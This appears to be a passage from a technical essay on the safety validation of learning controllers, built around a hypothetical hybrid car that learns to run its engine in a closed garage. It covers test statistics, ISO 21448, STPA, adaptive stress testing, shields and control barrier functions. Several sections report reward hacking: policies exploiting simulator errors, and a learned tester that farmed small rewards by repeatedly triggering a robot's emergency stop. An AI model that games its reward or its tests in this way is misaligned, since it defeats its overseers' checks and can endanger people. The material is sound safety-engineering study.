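Programmers who work separately may still make some of the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed together much more often than independent mistakes would explain. Researchers have argued over how much such experiments show, and this one studied programmers, not testers. But testers who work from the designers' specification start with the same omissions as the designers.

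In *Communications of the ACM*, Calo suggests that companies encourage outside researchers to throw "curveballs" at products already on sale, and promise in their terms of service not to sue over safety research. A firefighter would probably think of carbon monoxide sooner than a battery engineer. But outsiders can miss hazards too, like the heating technicians in the Iowa house, who never considered the car.

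### Policies that exploit the simulator's errors

A simulator's errors do more damage when engineers use it to choose a policy than when they use it to check one. Suppose a thousand candidate policies all actually burn 4 litres of petrol a day, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 litres. The policy with the best simulated score will appear to burn about 3.68 litres, because choosing the best score also selects for a favourable error. With a million candidates, the figure falls to about 3.51 litres.

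Simulator errors are usually systematic, so a learning controller can find them and learn behaviour that depends on them. Suppose the makers add air to the simulator but give every garage the ventilation of one with its door open. At 17 air changes an hour, the earlier calculation gave about 40 ppm of carbon monoxide, so a penalty that starts at 50 ppm would never apply. The controller would learn to run the engine, which could produce more than 2,000 ppm in a tight garage with the door shut.

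*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that policies can perform very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases", and can then endanger people near the real robot. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that powerful optimisers "inevitably" exploit even minor inaccuracies.

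*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a simulator is good enough. Singh studied a neural network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot, training walking policies inside many versions of this simulator and then testing them in a separate physics model. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. The recordings released with the original simulator may be part of the reason, because they cover 200 seconds of trotting in which the robot never falls. A network trained only on successful walking has little basis for predicting a fall, so a policy could stumble in the simulator without losing much reward.

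Making the simulator more accurate did not reliably prevent failures. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the original simulator using data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the physics model's behaviour better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed.

The simulator's uncertainty estimates ranked its predictions well by reliability, but only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 per cent expected from well-calibrated estimates. Singh studied one robot and one gait, built the physics model by hand, and tested nothing on a real robot, so the failure rates may not carry over to other systems.

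Dann and colleagues' word "inevitably" is probably too strong, since *The Reality Gap in Robotics* also finds great promise in recent transfers from simulators to real robots. As a remedy, Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an adversary that looks for policies whose results the simulator predicts poorly. They report that this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most to the policy, and that policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance.

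Engineers also notice exploitation easily when it spoils the task. A robot that relied on impossible friction in a simulator falls over in its first real test, and its engineers correct the simulator. The engine run would pass a real test, because the car does save petrol.

### Evidence about an earlier policy

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same from night to night. An adaptive controller can violate this assumption, because its policy may drift. If pₜ is the probability of a dangerous run on a car's night t, the chance of a clean trial with 100 cars is

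(1 − p₁)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰⁰ × … × (1 − p₉₀)¹⁰⁰

The trial therefore limits the average rate over the first 90 nights, but p₉₁ doesn't appear in the formula and could have any value.

Suppose the rate of dangerous runs starts at one in a million and doubles every 30 nights as the cars adapt. The expected number of dangerous runs in the trial is 0.03, so there is about a 97 per cent chance that none occur. A year after the sale, the engine would run dangerously on about one night in 220.

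Butler and Finelli's calculations also assume a constant failure rate. They note that a changing rate would require even more testing, because engineers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the system's operation. For Calo's car, that would mean testing policies that had already spent a year adapting to real households.

Freezing the policy largely restores the validity of the test statistics as long as conditions stay the same, but the real system can still change. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* observes that an accelerator drifts with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling, while its simulator does not change.

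Updates also weaken the evidence. If the makers release a new policy every month, the clean nights on record belong to older versions. A fleet of 100,000 cars, with customers as the test subjects, needs 30 nights to supply the 3 million clean nights that would bound the rate at one in a million. By then the next version is due.

For conventional software, reliability growth models use evidence from earlier versions to project how the failure rate will fall as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program that had failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and 0.08 per cent after its sixth. Reaching their one-in-a-billion target would have meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. The target for a car could be much less strict, but such a projection also depends on each version being better than the one before,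 which retraining doesn't guarantee.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a standard for functions that are dangerous even when they work as specified, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO recognises that a specification may be incomplete without anyone knowing it at the time. It considers the causes of hazards in functions that work as specified particularly relevant to machine learning.

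The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2, such as a car braking sharply because its radar mistakes a manhole cover for an obstacle | Area 1, such as ordinary braking behind a slowing lorry |
| **Unknown** | Area 3, such as a dangerous trigger that no one has found | Area 4, such as a harmless situation that no one has considered |

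Developers have to assess the risk in area 2 and, where necessary, reduce it by changing the function or restricting its use. For area 3, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that they must show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so finding many unknown scenarios doesn't necessarily make the car much safer.

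ISO's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The previous edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), lists long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests, randomised inputs and rare "corner cases". It also lists test cases derived partly from "error guessing", which depends heavily on the testers' assumptions.

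Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Developers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions, B. The system must not brake without reason more than once in B kilometres. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3B kilometres without any such braking, before any safety factor is applied. The example assumes that these events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but a controller that keeps learning may satisfy neither condition. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to shorten such road tests and found that none could fully replace them.

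Developers may also accept a known hazard if they consider it rare enough. In an example in the 2019 edition, an emergency braking system still reacts to a moving drinks can after the engineers have dealt with the other known triggers. They accept the risk because they assume a can will very rarely roll in front of the car.

Critics find the standard too loose. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) calls its binding part "rather sparse with requirements" and notes that the standard's initial risk evaluation leaves out how often people encounter the hazardous situation. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that this evaluation can be seen as a step backwards from ISO 26262. A looser standard lets developers choose methods suited to a new technology, but leaves more to their judgement.

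It is unclear whether the standard would cover Calo's garage. The standard excludes toxicity hazards "unless directly caused by the intended functionality". A lawyer could argue that saving fuel by running the engine is the intended functionality. But the standard applies to functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, and the makers might say that charging a parked car is not one of them. The standard does not cover boilers or ventilation fans.

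The numerical method also has trouble with kinds of harm that nobody predicted. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, developers start with a hazardous behaviour they have already identified, such as unintended braking, and repeat the calculation for each other behaviour on their list. The method can therefore allow for an unknown trigger, such as an object that nobody expected the radar to misread. But if nobody has listed starting the engine in a garage, the developers have no acceptance criterion for it and no reason to count it during a road test. ISO 21448 does require them to plan, before release, how they will monitor cars in use, and they may have to reassess the risk if a previously unidentified hazard is discovered.

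## Hazard analysis and directed search for failures

Under ISO 21448, developers can set a limit only for a dangerous behaviour that somebody has listed, so Calo's designers would have needed "starts the engine in a garage" on their list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps engineers make this list without guessing what a controller will do. Analysts start with the losses they refuse to accept, go through the commands the controller can give, and work out when each command would be dangerous. Directed search instead tests the finished controller in a simulator, where a second program varies the conditions and learns which ones make the controller fail.

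### From losses to constraints

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Name the losses, the hazards that lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller controls, with which commands and what feedback.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
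4. Work out the *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

A loss can involve anything valued by the people with a stake in the system, such as a life, a building or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the things its designers can at least partly control. A carmaker controls the exhaust but not the garage wall, so its hazard would be "the car emits exhaust into an enclosed space". Leaks, wind and temperature belong to the environment, where analysts assume the worst, so they don't have to settle whether a typical family would fall ill or die.

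The analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint that the car must not emit exhaust into an enclosed space. They can add a fallback for when that constraint is violated, such as "if exhaust does build up around the car, the car must detect it and stop the engine". Leveson and Thomas warn against choosing a particular device at this stage, because an early choice can keep the analysts from seeing better ones.

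The method covers ordinary failures and also accidents in which nothing breaks. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which led the software to shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes the unsafe control action as the computer disabling the thruster while the spacecraft is in the air. An analyst could have listed this action without knowing anything about the sensors.

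### The command "start engine"

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) lists four ways a controller's commands can lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give a command needed for safety, give an unsafe command, give a command too early or too late, or stop a command too soon or apply it for too long. The table applies these to the engine of Calo's car.

| "Start engine" | Unsafe context | Hazard | Constraint |
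|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The battery runs flat in a road tunnel | The car stops in traffic | The engine must start when the car needs it to keep moving |
| Given | The car is parked in a garage | Exhaust in an enclosed space | No engine start in an enclosed space |
| Given too early | The driver is about to leave, but the car is still indoors | Exhaust in an enclosed space | The car must leave on its electric motor first |
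| Given too late | The car is halfway across a junction with too little power to clear it | The car stops in traffic | The engine must start before power runs short |
| Stopped too soon | The engine stops before the battery can take over on a motorway | The car stops in traffic | The engine must run until the battery can take over |
| Run too long | The engine starts on the road and is still running after the car parks indoors | Exhaust in an enclosed space | The engine must stop once the car is parked indoors |

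The constraint in the second row applies beyond its context because the danger comes from trapped exhaust. It applies equally in a barn or an underground car park.

The other rows show where that constraint needs more work. A road tunnel is also an enclosed space, and a car that obeyed the rule literally could stop in the middle of one, so the designers would probably apply it only to parked cars. A driver with a flat battery needs some way to get out of the garage. Keyless cars have also killed people when the engine was already running as the car came in and was left on, which a ban on starting the engine would not prevent.

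Analysts can fill in this table without predicting what the controller will learn, because it doesn't mention petrol, charging or rewards. The second row covers a car that has learned to save fuel overnight, one that starts its engine at random to see what happens, one that has learned that a running engine brings its owner out with the charging cable, and a conventional hybrid with a programmed recharging rule. There may be endless reasons to start an engine, but a car with an engine, a motor and a charger might have only a dozen commands, which makes about 50 combinations of command and type of error.

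Learning matters again in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas call the information about the outside world that a controller bases its commands on its *process model*, and many loss scenarios begin with an error in that model. In a programmed car, an engineer can find the variable that records whether the car is indoors and work out how it could be wrong. A neural network may have no such variable. If it has learned to treat a live charging cable as the sign of a garage, an engineer who reads its millions of parameters will probably not notice. The constraint still holds, but the analysts can't easily tell how often the controller will issue commands that would violate it.

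### What the analysis can miss

If the analysts listed only the two hazards that Calo's designers had in mind, a crash and a stranded passenger, they would label an engine start in a garage "no hazard", because a parked car can't crash and its passengers are already home. STPA provides a systematic way to examine commands, but analysts still have to identify the hazards themselves.

The handbook's advice to describe losses without naming particular causes makes this mistake less likely. Analysts who write "loss of life or injury to people" instead of "collision" have a reason to consider every way a car can injure someone. Leveson and Thomas also suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten abstract hazards, because reviewers can spot a gap more easily in a short list.

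A list of contexts is harder to keep complete. For example, a car parked outdoors with its exhaust pipe buried in snow can fill its cabin with carbon monoxide, and the context "enclosed space" does not obviously cover this case.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation against older techniques, STPA cost less and found all the causal scenarios that the others found, plus many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some trials the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Those trials are the most persuasive because somebody knew the right answer in advance. But these results come from STPA's own developers, who refer readers to workshop presentations for the details, and STPA could still miss some scenarios even if it finds more than other methods.

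*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the fourth step. Its goals include helping newcomers who get stuck and giving reviewers "a way to review scenario completeness and find gaps".

Nobody can measure completeness directly without the full list of hazards. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish, and their method gives a rough estimate. If one team finds *a* unsafe contexts, a second team working separately finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

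N = ab/m

If one team finds 20 contexts and another finds 25, with 10 in common, the estimated total N is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. The teams have found 35 between them, so about 15 are missing. If they had 18 in common, N would be about 28, and they would have found 27 of those. The analysis would then look almost finished, but two teams that tend to miss the same contexts would produce the same result.

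This matters now that language models are being used as assistants. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses them to help generate unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. It argues that they speed up engineers' work and can process large amounts of information. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also treats the effort STPA requires as the main obstacle to its use. Both arguments are about effort, and producing a list faster doesn't necessarily make it more complete. A model might well suggest the snow-covered exhaust pipe that a tired analyst forgets, but if it works from the same description of the car as the human team, it will share some of the team's omissions.

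An assistant can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds unlogged model calls, governing instructions that change between runs, and a report that goes out by email before errors are resolved. Another hazard is that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A description written in good faith could also mislead the analysis. If the carmaker calls the engine a "range extender" in its document and never mentions exhaust, both the model and the engineers may overlook the exhaust gas.

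### A second learner that looks for failures

In directed search, the tester is a learning program. It sets the conditions, such as the weather, the battery's charge and the family's habits, and earns reward when the controller under test fails.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this approach on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two simulated aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In simplified form, the tester's score for an encounter was

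score = (R if the encounter fails, −d if it does not) + log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

where R is a fixed bonus, d is the closest distance between the aircraft, and pₜ is the probability of what the pilots happen to do at step t. The term −d rewards near misses, so the tester can improve before it has found a single failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the tester prefers likely failures to freakish ones. Without them, it could nearly always succeed by making a pilot swerve at the last moment.

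The same formula would apply to Calo's car. If a failure requires six independent conditions, each of which holds on one night in ten, the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −13.8. For a failure that requires only three of them, the sum is −6.9, so the tester would favour it.

Lee and colleagues searched for failures in simulated encounters and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system instructed all the pilots to climb at the same rate, so they stayed at the same height and kept converging. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs and could receive conflicting messages. The developers already knew about this problem, so the result is good evidence that the search works but weaker evidence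 that it can find unforeseen problems. Where the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a failure.

They also ran two systems side by side and looked for encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system failed. A carmaker could compare each retrained policy with the previous one in the same way. The comparison would miss any hazard the two versions share, so a policy that already starts a hybrid's engine in garages would be a poor baseline.

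*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driverless cars. It found that a tester using deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, identified failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search Lee and colleagues had used, and did so more efficiently.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

A score such as −d helps only if the designers know what a near miss looks like. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied failures that either happen or don't. They trained one set of controllers to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall, and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid controller fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would see too few falls to learn from.

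Earlier versions of the same controllers had failed more often during training, so the researchers used records from those versions to train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To test the finished controller, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed. The typical humanoid fell after an average of 33 episodes.

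Replaying the situations that had caused failures in training was less reliable. It found no failures in one of the humanoid controllers because that controller had learned to handle those situations, though it could still fall in others.

Uesato and colleagues assume that the final controller fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, and say that their method is insufficient otherwise. A fuel-saving strategy that emerges only late in training could violate this assumption. If the early policies never ran the engine overnight, their records would contain no household poisonings, and so nothing that would lead the predictor to select a night in the garage for testing.

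A search that concentrates on dangerous situations exaggerates how often the controller fails, but testers can correct for this with the same weights that statisticians use when training data differ from real use. Suppose a dangerous combination of conditions occurs on one real night in a million, and the tester includes it in one simulated night in ten. Each of those simulated nights gets a weight of one in 100,000, which is the real frequency divided by the simulated one. A thousand simulated nights would include about 100 of them, and adding their weights and dividing by a thousand gives the real frequency of one in a million.

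*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used this correction on a much larger scale. The researchers trained the vehicles around a driverless car to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because almost none of the data concerned crashes. The learning succeeded when they discarded the uncritical moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of all steps. In the resulting traffic, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic, and the weights corrected the estimate to the normal rate.

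| Test | Random testing | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: episodes to the first driving crash (median controller) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Uesato and colleagues: episodes to the humanoid's first fall (median controller) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Uesato and colleagues: episodes to estimate the driving crash rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Uesato and colleagues: episodes to estimate the humanoid's fall rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |
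| Feng and colleagues: tests to estimate the crash rate within 30 per cent, two-lane road | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Feng and colleagues: the same for a German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |

Finding one failure takes far less work than estimating a rate, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. The comparisons for Uesato and colleagues also leave out the time to train the predictor. With that time included, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

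Calo, in Communications of the ACM, recommended investing in tools that anticipate what robots will do, and mentioned the artificial city that the University of Michigan built for driverless cars. Feng and colleagues later tested a real hybrid car there and on a highway track, surrounding it with simulated traffic. They measured crashes and near misses, so they would not have counted a hazard such as the engine starting in a garage.

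### When the tester takes shortcuts

A tester that learns can hack its reward like any other learner. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, describe a clear case from a simulation of a factory robot that carries parts among human workers. The simulation ran the code of the robot's real controller. The tester tried to make the robot hit a simulated worker by controlling the worker's walking speed, up to 1.5 metres a second, and rate of turn.

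Each moment with a collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds involved. A moment without a collision scored e^(−d) if the robot was moving, where d is the distance in metres between the robot and the worker, and zero if the robot was still. One version of the tester received the sum of these scores. A moment with the robot moving half a metre from the worker scored about 0.61, so 165 such moments scored as much as a gentle collision.

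The tester learned to collect those small rewards. It walked the worker up to the robot until a laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped back so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. In some cases this stalled the simulations, and Huck and colleagues had to add a rule that ended such episodes. They then built a second version that earned only the highest score of each episode. They found no further reward hacking, and the average running time fell by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the setting.

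The experiment compared both testers with random walking in every combination of three starting positions and three scanner settings. Each method ran three times per combination, for 81 runs of up to 20,000 episodes each. By the researchers' count, the highest-score tester found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the sum-of-scores tester did so in 19. One of the collisions exposed a real design flaw, a gap between the areas that the laser scanners covered.

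More collisions did not mean many more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues distinguished up to nine kinds, by features such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. The highest-score tester found more kinds than random walking in four of the nine settings, the same number in four, and fewer in one. The study covered a single robot, and they don't claim that the results generalise. For unforeseen hazards, variety matters more than the total, because another collision of a familiar kind adds very little.

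Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had already observed that adaptive stress testing tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find accidents that no driver could have avoided. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. Huck and colleagues also had to decide which collisions to count. They excluded those in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, because neither would reveal a fault in the robot.

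### Giving the search something to find

A search can find only failures that its simulator can represent and its score can measure. The ACAS X simulator gave the aircraft perfect sensors, so the search could not find failures that depend on sensor noise. The simulator also left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic, so some of the failures the search found are even less likely than they appeared. The crash rates that Feng and colleagues estimated are only as accurate as their model of normal traffic.

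For Calo's car, hazard analysis can supply both the contents of the simulator and the score. The unsafe contexts in the "start engine" table show that the simulator has to contain garages, doors, charging cables that people forget, and trips that the car expects to make in the morning. The simplest score based on the hazard is the number of minutes the engine runs while the car is parked in an enclosed space. This requires no model of the air, so an error in the simulated ventilation can't hide the problem.

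It also makes the failure much easier to find. Three of the six conditions in the one-in-a-million example affect whether the controller runs the engine: the forgotten cable, the low battery and the long drive ahead. The closed door, the cold and the leaky wall mainly affect where the gas goes. Because STPA assumes the worst about the environment, the search needs only the first three, which coincide on one night in a thousand. Even the trial with 100 cars and 9,000 nights would have included about nine such engine runs, though nobody was counting them.

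A score based on carbon monoxide in the bedrooms would show which engine runs are the most dangerous, but the simulator would have to model the airflow accurately. A score based on the sensor beside the garage door would be the worst choice, because the tester would overlook the windy nights when exhaust bypasses the sensor.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) combine hazard analysis of a learned controller with failure tests in simulation. Their test case is a drone that delivers packages in a forest. They list the losses and hazards, divide the flight into phases, and work out the unsafe control actions for avoiding an obstacle, such as turning too late or too weakly. Since they can't identify the loss scenarios by inspecting the neural network, they look for them by experiment, increasing the wind in fixed steps. They don't use a second learner, but suggest replacing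 the fixed steps with a search that concentrates on high-risk conditions.

The drone got past a single tree every time in still air and in a light breeze. It succeeded in 95 per cent of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres a second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 per cent. The main cause of failure was avoiding action that was too strong or too weak. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss rare cases and that the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but did not report the results.

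They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres a second. This seems too generous. The rates appear to come from 20 flights each, so 95 per cent means that one flight failed, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. In still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. They list this as a hazard, but count those flights as successes because the drone did not crash.

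## Constraints on what the controller may do

Calo's designers can use hazard analysis to establish that the engine must not run while the car is parked in an enclosed space. They still have to ensure that a learning controller follows this rule, even while it experiments. They could reduce its reward when it breaks the rule, limit how often it may do so on average, have a separate component check every command, or calculate from the physics how hard the engine may run at each moment.

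| Method | What it guarantees | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the objective | Nothing about any particular night | A measurement of the harm and a price for it |
| Constrained Markov decision process | Usually that the expected cost stays under a limit, once learning has succeeded | A measurement of the harm, a limit, and enough data or a model to estimate the average |
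| Shield | That the controller never breaks a written rule, in training or in use | The rule in formal terms, and a simplified model that allows for everything the surroundings might do |
| Control barrier function | That a measured quantity never crosses its limit | Equations for how the quantity changes, a measurement of it, and an actuator strong enough to hold it back |

The last two guarantees hold only if the model is right.

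### Prices and budgets

The weight of a penalty is hard to choose. In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) trained a simulated driver to cross a junction while a second car approached, and penalised it for being there at the same time as the other car. With a penalty weight of 1, there were 614 collisions in 720 trials. A weight of 10 reduced them to 32, but a weight of 20 produced 81, so a heavier penalty is not always safer. In *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024) also say that badly tuned penalties in building controllers can lead to "catastrophic constraint violations".

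A *constrained Markov decision process* replaces the price with a budget. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, with its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. The constrained version adds a cost, and asks for the policy that will

maximise E[R] subject to E[K] ≤ d

where R is the total reward, K is the total cost, d is the limit and E means the expected value. The Chinese power-station controller described earlier used a constraint of this form.

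Because the limit applies to an average, it still allows single violations. Suppose the designers count each night the engine runs in the garage as one violation, and allow an expected 0.01 violations a night. Every run saves half a litre of petrol, so the best policy uses the whole allowance and runs the engine on one night in a hundred. In a fleet of 100,000 garaged cars, an average of 1,000 engines would run each night. Limiting the average concentration of the gas doesn't solve the problem, because a limit of 9 ppm averaged over 100 nights permits 99 nights with none and one at 900 ppm.

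Setting d to zero would forbid every run, but the controller would still have to try a run before it could learn the cost, as it would with a penalty. Tian and colleagues list constrained policy optimisation, a well-known algorithm for such problems, among the methods that fail to ensure safety during training.

Designers can also limit the probability of a violation. Polymenakos and colleagues propose a method that learns a statistical model of the system, including how uncertain each prediction is. Before trying a policy, the method estimates the chance that the policy will stay safe for the whole trial, and runs it only if the estimate is at least 90 per cent. It then adjusts the penalty weight automatically. There were 30 collisions in 526 trials, about 6 per cent, which is within the 10 per cent allowed. In one of the 48 training runs, the method never found a policy that met the threshold,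 so the car never set off. A carmaker would choose a much stricter threshold, but the estimate would still come from a model that the controller had learned.

### Shields

A *shield* is a separate component that blocks a learning controller's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one before learning starts, using a simplified model of the surroundings and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the learner's choice afterwards. It interferes only when an action could lead to a violation of the rule.

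Some rules can be checked by looking only at the present moment, such as "whenever the car is parked indoors, the engine is off". Others require planning. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. They model the problem as a game in which the surroundings behave in the worst possible way, and the shield forbids any action after which the surroundings could make a violation unavoidable.

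Suppose the makers want to limit the gas in the garage instead of banning the engine. They divide the concentration into levels numbered from 0 and forbid level 3. Running the engine for five minutes adds one or two levels, and leaving it off for five minutes might remove none. At level 1, another five minutes of running could bring the gas to level 3, so the shield keeps the engine off. At level 0, the shield can allow five minutes because the gas can reach level 2 at most. But if the engine has to run for at least ten minutes once it starts, to warm its catalytic converter, a start at level 0 could end at level 4, so the shield has to forbid starting the engine even in clean air.

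The shield examines only the action, so it protects regardless of how the controller learns or whether anyone understands its neural network. The protection does depend on the simplified model, which Alshiekh and colleagues require to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real surroundings can do. If a cold engine can add five levels in its first five minutes, the shield in this example will let through a start that breaks the rule.

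A controller that trains behind a shield may also keep proposing a forbidden action, which the shield replaces each time. If an update removed the shield, the controller would carry out that action. Huo and colleagues reduce this risk by subtracting reward in proportion to the distance between the proposed action and the corrected one, which gives the controller an incentive to stop proposing the forbidden action.

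### A barrier for the garage

A control barrier function is a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may let *h* shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −ah

where *a* is a positive constant. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−at), which gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero.

For the garage, let *h* be Cmax − C, the gap between the highest acceptable concentration of carbon monoxide and the present one. With an engine setting *u* between 0 and 1, the earlier gas equation becomes

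V dC/dt = uG − QC

where V is the garage's volume, G is the rate of emission at full setting and Q is the airflow. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives

u ≤ [QC + aV(Cmax − C)]/G

The term QC is the gas that ventilation removes. The other term is the extra gas the garage can still take, and it falls to zero as C approaches Cmax. At the limit, the engine may emit gas no faster than ventilation removes it.

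The earlier garage has a volume of 90 cubic metres and one air change an hour, and the engine emits 71.2 grams an hour. If Cmax is 35 ppm and *a* is 10 per hour, the highest permitted setting is 0.51 in clean air, 0.28 at 17.5 ppm and 0.05 at 35 ppm. A petrol engine can't run at a twentieth of its idling output, so in practice it would have to stop before the concentration reached 35 ppm. If *u* = 1 stands for idling, this barrier prevents the engine from ever starting.

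The controller has to estimate Q, since cars don't measure the airflow through garages. If the estimate is Q′ and the controller runs the engine as hard as the barrier allows, the concentration settles at

Cmax × aV/[aV − (Q′ − Q)]

as long as the error Q′ − Q is smaller than aV. If the error is larger, the barrier fails completely, because the permitted engine setting rises as the gas builds up.

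| Estimated airflow (m³ per hour) | Actual airflow (m³ per hour) | *a* (per hour) | Garage settles at (limit 35 ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 35 ppm |
| 90 | 27 | 10 | 38 ppm |
| 90 | 27 | 1 | 117 ppm |
| 1,530 (door open) | 27 (door closed) | 10 | 2,270 ppm |
| 0 | 27 | 10 | 34 ppm |

In the fourth row, the software treats the door as open. Every rise in the gas then increases the amount the formula predicts the wind will remove, and the engine reaches full power within about six minutes. This can happen even when the sensor reads correctly the whole time.

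The designers can fix this by assuming no ventilation, as in the last row. The barrier then holds whatever the real airflow is, and they give up only the last twentieth of the engine's output, which was unusable anyway.

The formula assumes that the controller adjusts the engine continuously. If it does so only once every Δt hours, the gas stays below the limit as long as aΔt is no more than 1. When *a* is 10, that means adjusting the engine at least once every six minutes. But G is also uncertain. The concentration in the cold Ford's garage in Iowa was more than 20 times what the average emission rate predicts. With 20 times the expected emissions and one adjustment a minute, the garage would go from clean air to well over 100 ppm in the first minute.

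A barrier suits a fan better than an engine because a fan can run at any speed. Rearranging the same inequality gives the minimum airflow that a ventilation controller must provide. With a car idling at full emission and the gas at 35 ppm, the fan must supply about 19 air changes an hour. If it can't, no permitted command satisfies the barrier, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What constraints covered in real and simulated buildings

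Trials in buildings show how such constraints work outside a textbook example. None of the five below constrains the quality of the air.

| Trial | Setting | What the limits cover | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
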